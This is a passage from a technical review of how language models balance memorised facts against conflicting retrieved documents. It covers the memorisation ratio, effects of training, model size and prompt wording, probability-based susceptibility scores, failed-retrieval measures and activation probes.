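Training on conflicts is a more direct way to lower the ratio. Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct answer in retrieved passages with a random one of the same type and added the altered copies to the training set, which grew by about a quarter. In these examples the reader had to give the substitute, so a memorised answer counted as an error. The table shows the effect on the memorisation ratio and on accuracy with unaltered passages, both in per cent.

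| Questions | M_R before | M_R after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| New, familiar answers | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| New, unfamiliar answers | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

The test used the same kind of swap as the training, so the fall in the ratio might only show that the reader had learned to handle swapped passages. Accuracy is better evidence that it had learned to read more carefully, because it was measured on ordinary passages and rose most on unfamiliar answers. Accuracy fell only on the training questions, presumably because the reader had previously answered some of those from memory.

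Developers still use this approach. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) expands the training data with examples that contradict the model's knowledge, to make the model rely more on retrieved text. But a model trained to accept every substitute will also accept false documents.

### How pretraining teaches a model to doubt its context

General-purpose models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the initial round of training on large amounts of text, where nobody pairs questions with passages. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, investigated how such a model comes to weigh its memory against its context. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people and changed one property of the text at a time:

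- **No repetition.** When each document stated a fact only once, the models memorised facts but never learned to use the context.
- **Repetition.** When documents stated each fact twice, the models could copy the second mention from the first. They learned both skills, but followed the context in almost every conflict, even when they knew the fact well.
- **Repetition with errors.** When 1 per cent of the first mentions were wrong, the models followed the context early in training and their memory later on.

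The last result probably occurred because copying could now be right at most 99 per cent of the time. Once the models' recall was more accurate than that, they made fewer errors by relying on memory.

This also made the models worse at using context, even for people they had never encountered. They answered only 31.5 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 84.0 per cent when some people appeared in the training text much more often than others, as in real text. Models trained on this uneven text kept their remembered answers about the most common people and followed the context about the rarest. They followed the context even for some facts about rare people that they could recall without it, so ignorance does not fully explain why models abandon remembered facts about obscure subjects more easily.

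Kim and colleagues tested copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in pretraining and found that these models also followed the context at first and shifted towards memory later. But nobody varied Pythia's training text, so this is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiment with invented people.

### Instruction tuning can move the ratio either way

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and hold conversations. This post-training makes some models rely more on the text the user supplies. Kim and colleagues compared two models before and after instruction tuning on Tulu, a public set of example instructions and replies. Pythia-6.9B's original answers fell from 86.8 to 18.3 per cent of responses, while its substitute answers rose from 5.3 to 77.7 per cent. Its memorisation ratio therefore fell from 94 to 19 per cent. Olmo-7B's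 ratio fell from 59 to 23 per cent.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, found the opposite in three newer models. The researchers stated a false fact either in one short sentence or in a longer passage with supporting details. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model followed the false fact before and after its developer's instruction tuning.

| Model | Short sentence, before | Short sentence, after | Longer passage, before | Longer passage, after |
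|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Instruction tuning made these models much more likely to reject a bare assertion but hardly affected how they treated a detailed passage. Pandere and colleagues point out that the tuning therefore gives little protection against well-written misinformation, and might also lead the models to reject a true update that is stated briefly.

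In a single study, Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training raised the retention rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The table shows the change in percentage points from each base model to its post-trained versions, averaged over model sizes. Ministral-3 has two such versions, one for following instructions and one for reasoning step by step.

| Relation | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
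|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Official language | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| Book's author | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Athlete's sport | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Company's headquarters | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company's founder | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Average | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

These averages combine very different results. On book authors, post-training lowered the retention rate of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 59.8 points but raised that of the 14-billion-parameter model by 7.2 points.

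Qwen-2.5 and Qwen3 may have moved in opposite directions because their training differed. The kind of fact probably does not explain it, because both studies took their facts from the same dataset. About 70 per cent of Pandere and colleagues' questions for Qwen-2.5-3B were about athletes' sports, and on those the retention rate of the similarly sized Qwen3-4B rose by only 1.1 points.

Both studies also gave the tuned models plain text, without the chat formatting that marks the user's turn. This kept the input identical for base and tuned models, but people normally use tuned models with that formatting, so the effect could differ in a real conversation.

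The content of the tuning data offers a partial explanation for why instruction tuning can make models rely less on context. Goyal, Baek and colleagues, in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, followed Llama, Mistral and Pythia models through instruction tuning. Reliance on context first rose and then gradually fell, while scores on standard tests kept improving. They attribute the fall to examples in which the context repeats what the model already knows, since the model can answer these without reading the context. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three common tuning datasets depend on the context.

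If a model's reliance on context rises and then falls during tuning, it could end up higher or lower than it started, depending on when tuning stops. Kim and colleagues' before-and-after figures are therefore compatible with Goyal and colleagues' result, even though both studies used Pythia and Tulu.

Kim and colleagues also showed that developers can choose tuning data to make a model rely more or less on memory. Further training on error-free documents made one of their small models rely less on memory, while training on documents with errors made another rely more on it, especially for facts it had learned well. They suggest using cleaner data for systems that search curated legal or medical collections, and noisier data for systems that search the web.

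Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to imitate. The comparisons of Qwen3 and Ministral-3 can't isolate its effect because the finished models had been through several kinds of post-training.

### Do larger models rely more on memory?

Longpre and colleagues trained T5 readers of four sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. On the training questions and on new questions whose answers appeared in the training set, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15 per cent in the smallest reader to at least 50 per cent in the largest, with no sign of levelling off. In the largest readers, it rose even for answers that were not in the training set.

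Later studies mostly agree. Kim and colleagues compared Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that the larger ones ended pretraining with a stronger preference for memory. Du, Kümpel and colleagues tested 18 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 30 billion parameters in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), and found that the larger ones tended to accept users' false statements less often. They counted a statement as accepted only if the model answered "no" to the true fact and "yes" to the false one. A model that generally tends to answer "no" would therefore seem to resist false statements, whatever it remembered.

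Across Fouilhé and colleagues' 31 models, the rank correlation between size and retention was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model had a higher retention rate. But larger models have also memorised more answers, which can raise the ratio by itself, as in the earlier example of models A and B. If two readers have memorised 28 and 100 per cent of the answers, and each keeps half of those and otherwise copies the passage, their ratios are 14 and 50 per cent. These are similar to the ratios of the smallest and largest T5 readers.

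The correlations for individual relations suggest that knowledge explains part of the effect. They were between 0.77 and 0.81 for authors, founders, headquarters and sports, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which all but the smaller models knew well. These lower correlations are still positive, so size may also have an effect independent of knowledge. A fairer test would compare models from one family on facts that all of them remember equally well.

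Size is a poor predictor of retention rate across model families. The Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, had an average retention rate of 21 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the Ministral-3 Instruct models, the largest of which has 14 billion. More capable models do not necessarily answer from memory when a document contradicts it, as GPT-5.5's results with outdated medical guidance showed.

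A larger model will therefore probably keep more remembered answers than a smaller one from the same family with similar training, at least when given a short false statement. The evidence does not support a general claim that larger models ignore their documents. Chen and colleagues' FiD readers all had about 770 million parameters, yet their memorisation ratios on a single altered passage from Natural Questions ranged from 0.4 to 14.1 per cent, depending on how many passages they had trained on.

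## Instructions, phrasing and earlier turns in the conversation

A model's memorisation ratio can be near zero under one prompt and above 90 per cent under another, even with the same question and the same false document. The ratio changes if the prompt names a preferred source, words the question differently or includes an answer the model gave earlier.

### One false sentence, five prompts

The 450 PopQA questions that Jeripity Venkata used to compare well-known and obscure subjects also show how much the prompt matters. For each question, all five models received the same false sentence, and only the text around it changed:

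- **Sentence alone:** the false sentence, then the question.
- **Reported answer:** the same, after the words "You said" and the model's closed-book answer.
- **Earlier turn:** a conversation in which the user asks the question and the model gives its closed-book answer. The user then writes "New source disagrees", adds the false sentence and asks again.
- **Document only:** an instruction to use only the document and no prior knowledge.
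- **Memory only:** an instruction to use the model's own knowledge, with a warning that the document may contain errors.

The table shows how often, in per cent, each model followed the false sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone | Reported answer | Earlier turn | Document only | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
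| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The instructions had the largest effect. GPT-5.5 and Claude accepted almost every false sentence when it stood alone, but almost none when the prompt told them to use their own knowledge. Llama and DeepSeek followed that instruction much less often.

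The last two columns cover only 100 of the questions and leave out replies that gave neither answer. The paper also reports the memory-only results with every reply included, so the counts can be recovered. Claude followed the sentence 5 times in 100, and 5 is 7.6 per cent of 66, so 34 of its replies gave neither answer. Gemini gave neither answer in 49 replies.

DeepSeek's memorisation ratio was about 28 per cent after an earlier turn and 29 per cent when it was told to use its own knowledge, so the two prompts had nearly the same effect. Its row is misleading because the difference in counting makes DeepSeek seem to follow the sentence more often with the instruction than after the earlier turn.

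The study has other limits. PopQA asks mostly about films, books and other creative works, and the text given to the model was one unsourced sentence, which is much weaker evidence than most real documents. The scoring relied on simple string matching. The differences between prompts are mostly too large for these problems to explain, but the exact percentages may not carry over to other tests.

### When the model has already answered

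The earlier turn made GPT-5.5 and Claude more resistant, especially on well-known subjects. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 94.6 per cent of obscure subjects, 86.0 per cent of the middle group and 71.0 per cent of well-known ones, a decline almost identical to Claude's (from 95 to 72 per cent). (The paper's discussion gives 94.6 per cent as the figure for well-known subjects, but its table shows otherwise.)

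Jeripity Venkata concludes that a model's memory competes with the document when the model has already answered earlier in the conversation, and that just reporting the model's answer does not have this effect on GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini. The experiment can't fully support this, because only the earlier-turn prompt contains the words "New source disagrees". Pointing out the conflict might make a model more cautious even if it had not answered before.

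The earlier answer is part of the prompt, so strictly it is contextual knowledge. A model that repeats it may be copying from the conversation instead of recalling the fact. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked a different yes-no question about the same subject. Changing this one token shifted the second answer in 22 open models. The models had not chosen the first answer, so their memory of the facts can't explain the shift.

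The popularity pattern suggests that memory still contributed to Jeripity Venkata's results, since an earlier answer is as easy to copy for an obscure film as for a famous one. A better test would insert a wrong answer that the model had never given. If the model kept the inserted answer as often as it keeps its own, the resistance would come from the conversation.

A model can also be more likely to follow the false sentence when its earlier answer was wrong. With the reported-answer prompt, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0 per cent of the questions it had got wrong closed-book and 56.6 per cent of those it had got right. The gap was under 5 percentage points for the other four models.

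Developers can use the same effect deliberately. Pham Van and Tran built a system in which the model writes down what it remembers before answering. They tested it with wrong contexts on questions the model could answer unaided. With an ordinary prompt that allowed the models to use their own knowledge, Qwen answered correctly only 8.2 per cent of the time and Llama 12.0 per cent. The full system, which also weighs the candidate answers and can abstain, raised this to 67.0 and 32.2 per cent. The models therefore had much of the knowledge available but did not use it with the ordinary prompt.

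### Tasks that need the document, memory, both or neither

Some tasks require a model to answer from a particular source, either the text it is given or its memory. *Task Matters* used the same facts in several tasks and gave models a passage that agreed with their memory, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's scores out of 100. The document and memory rows show accuracy, and the other two show F1, which gives partial credit.

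| Task | Source needed | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | Neither | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Answer only from the passage | Document | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Answer only from its own knowledge | Memory | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Give both the passage's answer and its own | Both | 84.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 |

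Contradictions made little difference to copying but lowered the scores on every other task. The score for giving both answers was 61.5, lower than the score of about 67 that a model would get by always naming just one of the two. Qwen gave exactly the right pair in 0.5 per cent of these cases.

GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, also had difficulty. When told to use only its own knowledge, it was right 89.2 per cent of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7 per cent if the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8 per cent if the contradiction was implausible. On the document-only task, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed.

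This is far from the result in Jeripity Venkata's tests, where GPT-5.5 and Claude followed the instruction almost perfectly. The models were different, but so was almost everything else about the tests. *Task Matters* used longer passages and questions with more than one defensible answer, and the models had to write an explanation before choosing from four options. A detailed passage is probably harder to ignore than a single sentence, while a list that includes the remembered answer may make it harder to follow an instruction to use only the document.

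The same model can also follow instructions in one study and not in another. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to summarise documents of about 264 words. The summaries reported the document's main claim faithfully 99 per cent of the time when it agreed with the model's beliefs, but 66.7 per cent of the time when it contradicted them. Asking Claude to reason first lowered the rate for contradictory claims to 10.3 per cent.

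These figures are not directly comparable with the 100 per cent in Jeripity Venkata's document-only test. Many of the documents contained health misinformation or social stereotypes, and Claude often refused to summarise those, whereas a memorisation ratio would exclude refusals. Still, the result shows that perfect compliance with instructions on questions about film directors need not extend to more sensitive subjects.

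More forceful wording does not reliably help. *Task Matters* compared "Try to answer based on" with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". The stronger wording raised Mistral-7B's average score across all tasks from 45.7 to 49.5 but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 45.2 to 30.8. On document-only questions with a plausible contradiction, it also lowered Mistral's score slightly, from 57.8 to 53.9.

### Telling the model to check

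Jeripity Venkata suggests that prompting a model to check claims against its own knowledge might protect it from false documents, but notes that nobody had tested this against deliberate attacks. Lai and Huang (2026) tested a similar idea in *FutureBench*, using 1,827 questions about events that happened before the models' training ended. Each question came with a true passage and a false one.

The baseline prompt told the model to use both sources and, if they disagreed, to give the answer it believed. The "verify" prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to treat the passage as the primary basis for its answer. The table shows the results in per cent.

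| Model | False passage followed, baseline | False passage followed, verify | Right with true passage, baseline | Right with true passage, verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |

The verify prompt made every model accept more false passages and often decline to answer when the passage was true.

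The likely cause is the priority given to the passage. In a second experiment, on 902 questions about more recent events, Lai and Huang added a prompt that gave the passage priority but did not include a check. o4-mini followed the false passage 82.3 per cent of the time with the baseline prompt, 97.3 per cent with priority alone and 95.6 per cent with priority and a check. The check therefore offset only a small part of the effect of the priority rule. All five models followed the false passage more often with priority alone than with the baseline prompt, and less often when a check was added to the priority rule. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of each instruction.

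A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to prioritise its own knowledge worked much better on the older events. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 followed the false passage on 12.9 per cent of the questions it could answer unaided, down from 33.1 per cent at baseline. Its accuracy with true passages barely changed. For o4-mini, the same prompt reduced the rate from 21.9 to 13.8 per cent.

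Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and judged the answers, with no human check. GPT-5.1, as a second judge, agreed with it on 92 per cent of a sample of 200. The study dates from November 2026, but its newest model, GPT-5.1, was a year old by then, so newer models may respond differently.

### Small changes in wording

A prompt can also change the result without mentioning either source. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false statement about a country's capital and asked for the capital in five ways:

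- "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"
- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital with the first wording, but gave it 95.0 per cent of the time with "Of course". Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 2.1 to 95.2 per cent. The effect was only 7 to 16 points in the GPT-2 models, but reached at least 67 points in every newer family.

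The largest effect is 80 percentage points in the paper's abstract but 95 in the main text. The 80-point figure seems to come from a test of only the Pythia models, which measured how often they chose the false capital, with and without unrelated text in the prompt. The 95-point figure is Qwen3-14B's result in a test of all 31 models, which measured how often they chose the true capital, without the unrelated text.

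"Of course" makes the true capital a natural continuation, because people usually write it before something widely known. But Qwen3-14B also gave the true capital 71.0 per cent of the time after the plain "The capital of Poland is", which contains no such hint. The question-and-answer format must therefore have made this model more likely to copy the false capital.

Unrelated text can also affect a model's answer. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens on plant-cell biology between the false statement and the question. Pythia-2.8B then chose the false capital 93 per cent of the time, up from 29 per cent. The same text lowered the share by 28.2 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model. When the biology text came before the false statement instead, Pythia-2.8B chose the false capital only 41 per cent of the time.

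By contrast, a passage of similar length that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models give the false answer more often, by 1 to 57 points. The content of the added text therefore has a more consistent effect than its length.

Some of this apparent use of context may be simple copying. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement to one like "The capital of Poland is not London". Pythia-160M still preferred the named city over the true capital 97 per cent of the time. For the largest Pythia model, the change reduced that share from 51 to 9 per cent. A low memorisation ratio in a very small model may therefore only mean that the model repeats the last suitable name.

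These plain-text tests covered only open models, so the effects might be smaller in an ordinary conversation with a commercial model. Until someone tests that, a ratio measured with a single wording is weak evidence about how a model behaves in general.

### Measuring the default and the response to instructions

If the prompt expresses no preference, the ratio records a default policy, meaning which source the model favours when nobody has told it which to trust. If the prompt names a source, the ratio mainly records obedience. Pham Van and Tran's analysis helps to explain the difference. When exactly one of the two sources is right, the odds in favour of the document are

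P(document right | E) / P(memory right | E) = (ρ_d / ρ_m) × P(E | document right) / P(E | memory right),

where E is everything the model can observe about the two sources, and ρ_d and ρ_m are the shares of conflicts in which the document and the memory are right. The first factor depends on where the documents come from, which a neutral prompt does not reveal. The model has to fall back on whatever default it acquired in training. An instruction to use only the document removes the need to estimate the odds at all.

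Testers should ask every question under three conditions: with no instruction, with an instruction to use only the document, and with an instruction to use only memory. A model that followed the instructions perfectly would have a ratio of 0 per cent when told to use only the document and 100 per cent when told to use only memory. With no instruction, the correct ratio depends on how reliable the documents are.

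Jeripity Venkata's study comes close to this design. The table gives memorisation ratios, in per cent, calculated from its results. The figures for the neutral prompt are upper limits, because the paper does not give the number of other answers for that prompt.

| Model | Neutral | Document only | Memory only | Coverage, memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | at most 1.6 | 0 | 93.9 | 82 |
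| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at most 0.9 | 0 | 92.4 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | at most 2.4 | 0 | 88.2 | 51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | at most 15.3 | 0 | 49.4 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V3 | at most 4.0 | 0 | 29.2 | 89 |

Gemini and DeepSeek look almost identical on the neutral prompt. When told to answer from memory (the memory-only column), Gemini usually ignored the false sentence, at least when it gave one of the two answers, while DeepSeek usually did not. Ignorance may explain part of the gap, since DeepSeek answered only 39.6 per cent of the questions correctly closed-book. But Gemini answered only 46.2 per cent correctly, and DeepSeek still followed the false sentence for 39 per cent of well-known subjects. Counting only the questions each model answered correctly closed-book would show how much of the gap is due to ignorance.

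The comparison is most informative question by question. If a model gives the substitute under the neutral prompt and the original under the memory-only prompt, it still had access to the remembered answer. Lai and Huang found this pattern with their own prompts. GPT-5.1 switched from the right answer to the false one on 552 questions when the baseline prompt was replaced with the verify prompt. It gave the right answer again on 546 of them under the prompt that warned of misleading passages.

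A few precautions would make the three ratios more reliable. The tester should start a new conversation for each question, and treat any test where the conversation already contains an answer as a separate condition. The tester should also try several wordings of the question and of each instruction, publish them all, and report the spread as well as the average. Some of the documents should be correct and contain facts the model does not know, because otherwise a model that ignored every document would seem good at resisting false ones.

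The most useful ratio for a particular product is measured with that product's own prompt. A developer who tells the model to treat retrieved pages as its primary source has changed the model's default behaviour, and a test with a neutral prompt would not measure that change.

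## Measures based on probabilities, failed retrieval and internal activity

The memorisation ratio counts only final answers, so it does not show how probable the model considered the alternative. Suppose two models always give the substitute answer, but one gives it a probability of 51 per cent and the other 99 per cent. Both have a ratio of zero, although a slightly less convincing document might change only the first model's answer. The ratio also requires documents that contradict the model, and it infers an answer's source from its wording. Other measures avoid some of these limits, usually by making new assumptions.

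### How far a text moves the probabilities

Du and colleagues look at how a text changes the probabilities of all possible answers. For a question q about an entity e, the persuasion score of a text c is

ψ(c, q(e)) = Σ p(a | c, q(e)) · log [p(a | c, q(e)) / p(a | q(e))],

summed over every possible answer a. The first probability is that of the answer with the text in the prompt, and p(a | q(e)) is its probability without the text. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a score of 0 means that the text changed nothing.

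Two invented cases show how the score can differ from a count. In each, the model chooses between the original and the substitute answer.

| Original / substitute before (%) | After (%) | Calculation | Score (nats) | Top answer changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 60 / 40 | 0.6 · log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.2) | 0.105 | No |
| 55 / 45 | 45 / 55 | 0.45 · log(0.45/0.55) + 0.55 · log(0.55/0.45) | 0.020 | Yes |

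The shift from 80 to 60 per cent has five times the persuasion score of the shift from 55 to 45, but only the second shift would change a count of final answers.

The score works for any text, including text that agrees with what the model remembers. But it doesn't show which way the text moves the model, because it rises whether the model shifts towards the text's answer, towards some other answer or further towards its original one. Du and colleagues tested whether high scores tend to go with changed answers in Pythia-6.9B, using 122 kinds of question. For 59 per cent of them, the texts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher scores than the texts that left the original answer in place. When they put the questions in yes-no form, which they call "closed", this was true for only 34 per cent.

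The susceptibility score describes the entity instead of the text. It is the average persuasion score over many texts:

χ(q(e)) = Σ p(c) · ψ(c, q(e)).

This average equals the mutual information between text and answer, meaning how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the answer. The two are equal only if the probabilities "without" the text are themselves an average over all the texts, which is how Du and colleagues define them. So if every text named London as Poland's capital and the model always answered London, its susceptibility would be zero, because its answer would not depend on which text it read, although the memorisation ratio would show that it had followed every text.

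Du and colleagues avoided this extreme by using varied texts. For each kind of question, they wrote 600 short statements about 100 entities, 50 real and 50 invented. These included plain, emphatic ("definitely") and negative ("is not") statements. Each entity appeared in only six of the 600, so its susceptibility mostly reflects statements about other entities.

### Susceptibility and the ratio for each entity

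Du and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B the highest susceptibility scores fell as the memorisation ratio rose, but many entities with a low ratio also had low scores. The ratio therefore seems to limit how high susceptibility can be, but not to predict its value. This fits the two cases above. If a model's answer often changes, its probabilities may have moved a long way, or its top answers may have been almost equally probable from the start. If its answer rarely changes, the probabilities have usually moved little.

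Beneath this ceiling, typical susceptibility mostly fell as the ratio rose for open questions, but mostly rose with it for closed questions. The exception among open questions was the group of entities with ratios below 20 per cent, which probably included some that the model knew nothing about. The original answer to every closed question was "yes", and Du and colleagues suggest that the texts may have made the model more confident in that word. A model that moves from a weak "yes" to a strong one has kept its answer, so its ratio and susceptibility can both be high.

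The susceptibility results match the earlier findings on well-known subjects. Real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question and 61 of the closed ones. Entities that appeared more often with their answers in the training data also tended to be less susceptible, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

Calculating the probability of every possible answer takes too much computation, so Du and colleagues based both scores on only the probabilities of the next token. The scores therefore miss any change between answers that begin with the same token, such as New York and New Delhi. They also depend on which texts the model is given. Emphatic statements were more persuasive than plain ones, mainly on closed questions, but Jeripity Venkata notes that assertiveness barely correlates with how much models use real documents. An entity's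 susceptibility to 600 template sentences may therefore poorly predict its susceptibility to retrieved pages.

### Correct answers after failed retrieval

A tester can also avoid writing conflicts by looking at what happens when a search finds nothing useful. Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, did this with WebQA, a set of questions about one or two images. Each question comes with sources labelled as correct and others labelled as distractors. They proposed two measures:

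- **Unsupported correctness rate:** among the questions for which the retriever found no correct source, the share that the model still answered correctly.
- **Parametric proxy rate:** accuracy with random distractors divided by accuracy with the correct sources.

When GPT-4o chose its own sources, it found no correct one for 401 questions and answered 104 of those correctly, an unsupported correctness rate of 26 per cent. When it found the correct sources, it was right 59 per cent of the time. The table compares four models, including MH-VoLTA, a small model that Carragher and colleagues trained for this task. Of the retrievers, UniVL-DR found correct sources most often.

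| Model | Trained on WebQA | Right with random distractors (%) | Right when UniVL-DR failed (%) | Parametric proxy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 17.4 | 42.0 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2 | No | 26.0 | 43.8 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2, fine-tuned | Yes | 44.9 | 52.1 | 0.77 |
| MH-VoLTA | Yes | 59.5 | 61.6 | 0.82 |

Carragher and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models rely more on memory. That may be right, but guessing inflates both measures, as it distorts ratios from yes-no questions. Of the questions they list by type, 62 per cent are yes-no. Without the right sources, a model that remembered nothing, guessed "yes" or "no" at random and got every other question wrong would be right about 31 per cent of the time. If it answered 90 per cent correctly with the right sources, its parametric proxy rate would be 0.34, slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

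GPT-4o's 17.4 per cent is below even this guessing level. It probably declined to answer many questions, or answered in words that the scoring program did not accept, so its low rate may reflect caution as much as a lack of reliance on memory. Fine-tuning could teach a model which answers are common for each type of question, which would raise its accuracy with random distractors even if it had memorised nothing about the things in the images.

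Mislabelled sources are a separate problem, because they cause some answers that the model read in a source to be counted as recall. GPT-4o was right on 17.4 per cent of questions with random distractors, but on 42.0 per cent of those where the retriever UniVL-DR had supposedly failed. The model's memory was the same in both tests. Carragher and colleagues explain that many sources labelled as distractors contain enough evidence to answer the question, and a better retriever is more likely to find them.

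Irrelevant sources can also make a model seem to remember less than it does. Jeripity Venkata cites tests on six models where, in more than 60 per cent of cases, an unrelated passage stopped them from giving an answer they remembered. If distractors have a similar effect on WebQA, accuracy with random distractors understates what the models remember.

A tester could reduce these problems by adding a round with no sources, estimating the guessing rate for each type of question and reading a sample of the failed retrievals. The result would still measure something different from the memorisation ratio, because a system might answer from memory whenever a search fails and yet follow every document that contradicts its memory.

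### Real and invented versions of the same document

If memory helps a model read, the model should do worse on a document about things it has never encountered. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested this in *MemoReason* (September 2026). They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten versions of each introduction, replacing the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones.

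Rules kept the altered passages logically consistent. For example, if a passage divides fourteen casualties into nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. An AI agent drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people then checked them and changed almost half of the question-answer pairs.

The table shows results for four of the nine models. The error ratio is the error rate on invented documents divided by the error rate on real ones. For reasoning questions whose answer changed between versions, the last column shows how many of the wrong responses gave the answer from the real document.

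| Model | Right, real (%) | Right, invented (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio | Errors giving the real answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 3.4 | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 3.4 | 1.53 | 1.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 5.3 | 1.28 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 1.4 | 1.06 | 3.2 |

When a question required reasoning and its answer had changed, all nine models did 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points worse on invented documents. Yet they rarely gave the answer from the real document, and Claude did so in only about six or seven of its 325 errors. Familiar content seems to help models reason but not to supply the answer directly.

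The difficulty of reading invented names does not seem to explain the drop by itself. On questions with the same answer in both versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse, although the surrounding names were just as strange. Invented names may still be harder to write out as answers, but that can't explain the drop on arithmetic questions, which was significant for six models.

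No single figure in the table is enough to rank the models. Llama's gap is small partly because it makes many errors on the real documents. Claude is the most accurate on both versions of the documents but has the largest relative increase in errors. Step-by-step reasoning did not close the gap. OLMo-3's reasoning model was more accurate than its instruction-tuned model by 15.0 points on real reasoning questions and 12.6 points on invented ones.

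The low share of real answers does not imply that these models would have a low memorisation ratio, because a fully invented document gives the subject a new name, and the question then does little to prompt the model to recall the original fact. Conflicts arise when only some details are invented. Tighidet and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they replaced up to half of the details, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. They attribute the dip to clashes between the document and what the models remember about the subjects that kept their real names. A half-altered document may also contain more misleading clues than a fully altered one.

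### Probes that predict the source

The measures so far depend on a model's output. Researchers can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing the text. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer came from memory or from the document.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, gave four models a false statement such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", followed by a question about the same fact. Their probe used the model's activations to predict whether the answer came from memory or from the statement, with up to 87 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50. But they labelled each example by the model's answer, as a memorisation ratio does, and dropped responses that matched neither candidate answer. The result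 therefore shows that activations can predict which answer the model will give, but it can't independently confirm that an answer came from memory, because the researchers inferred the source from the answer itself.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this circularity by training a probe on examples with only one available source and therefore no conflict. They first tested whether a model could produce a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it.

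They then applied the probe to the conflict prompts from the 2024 study. Its predictions matched the labels based on the models' answers with a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, depending on the model. This score averages performance on the two sources, and 1 is perfect agreement. The original probe scored 0.64 to 0.76 on the same test, even though its training had included conflicts.

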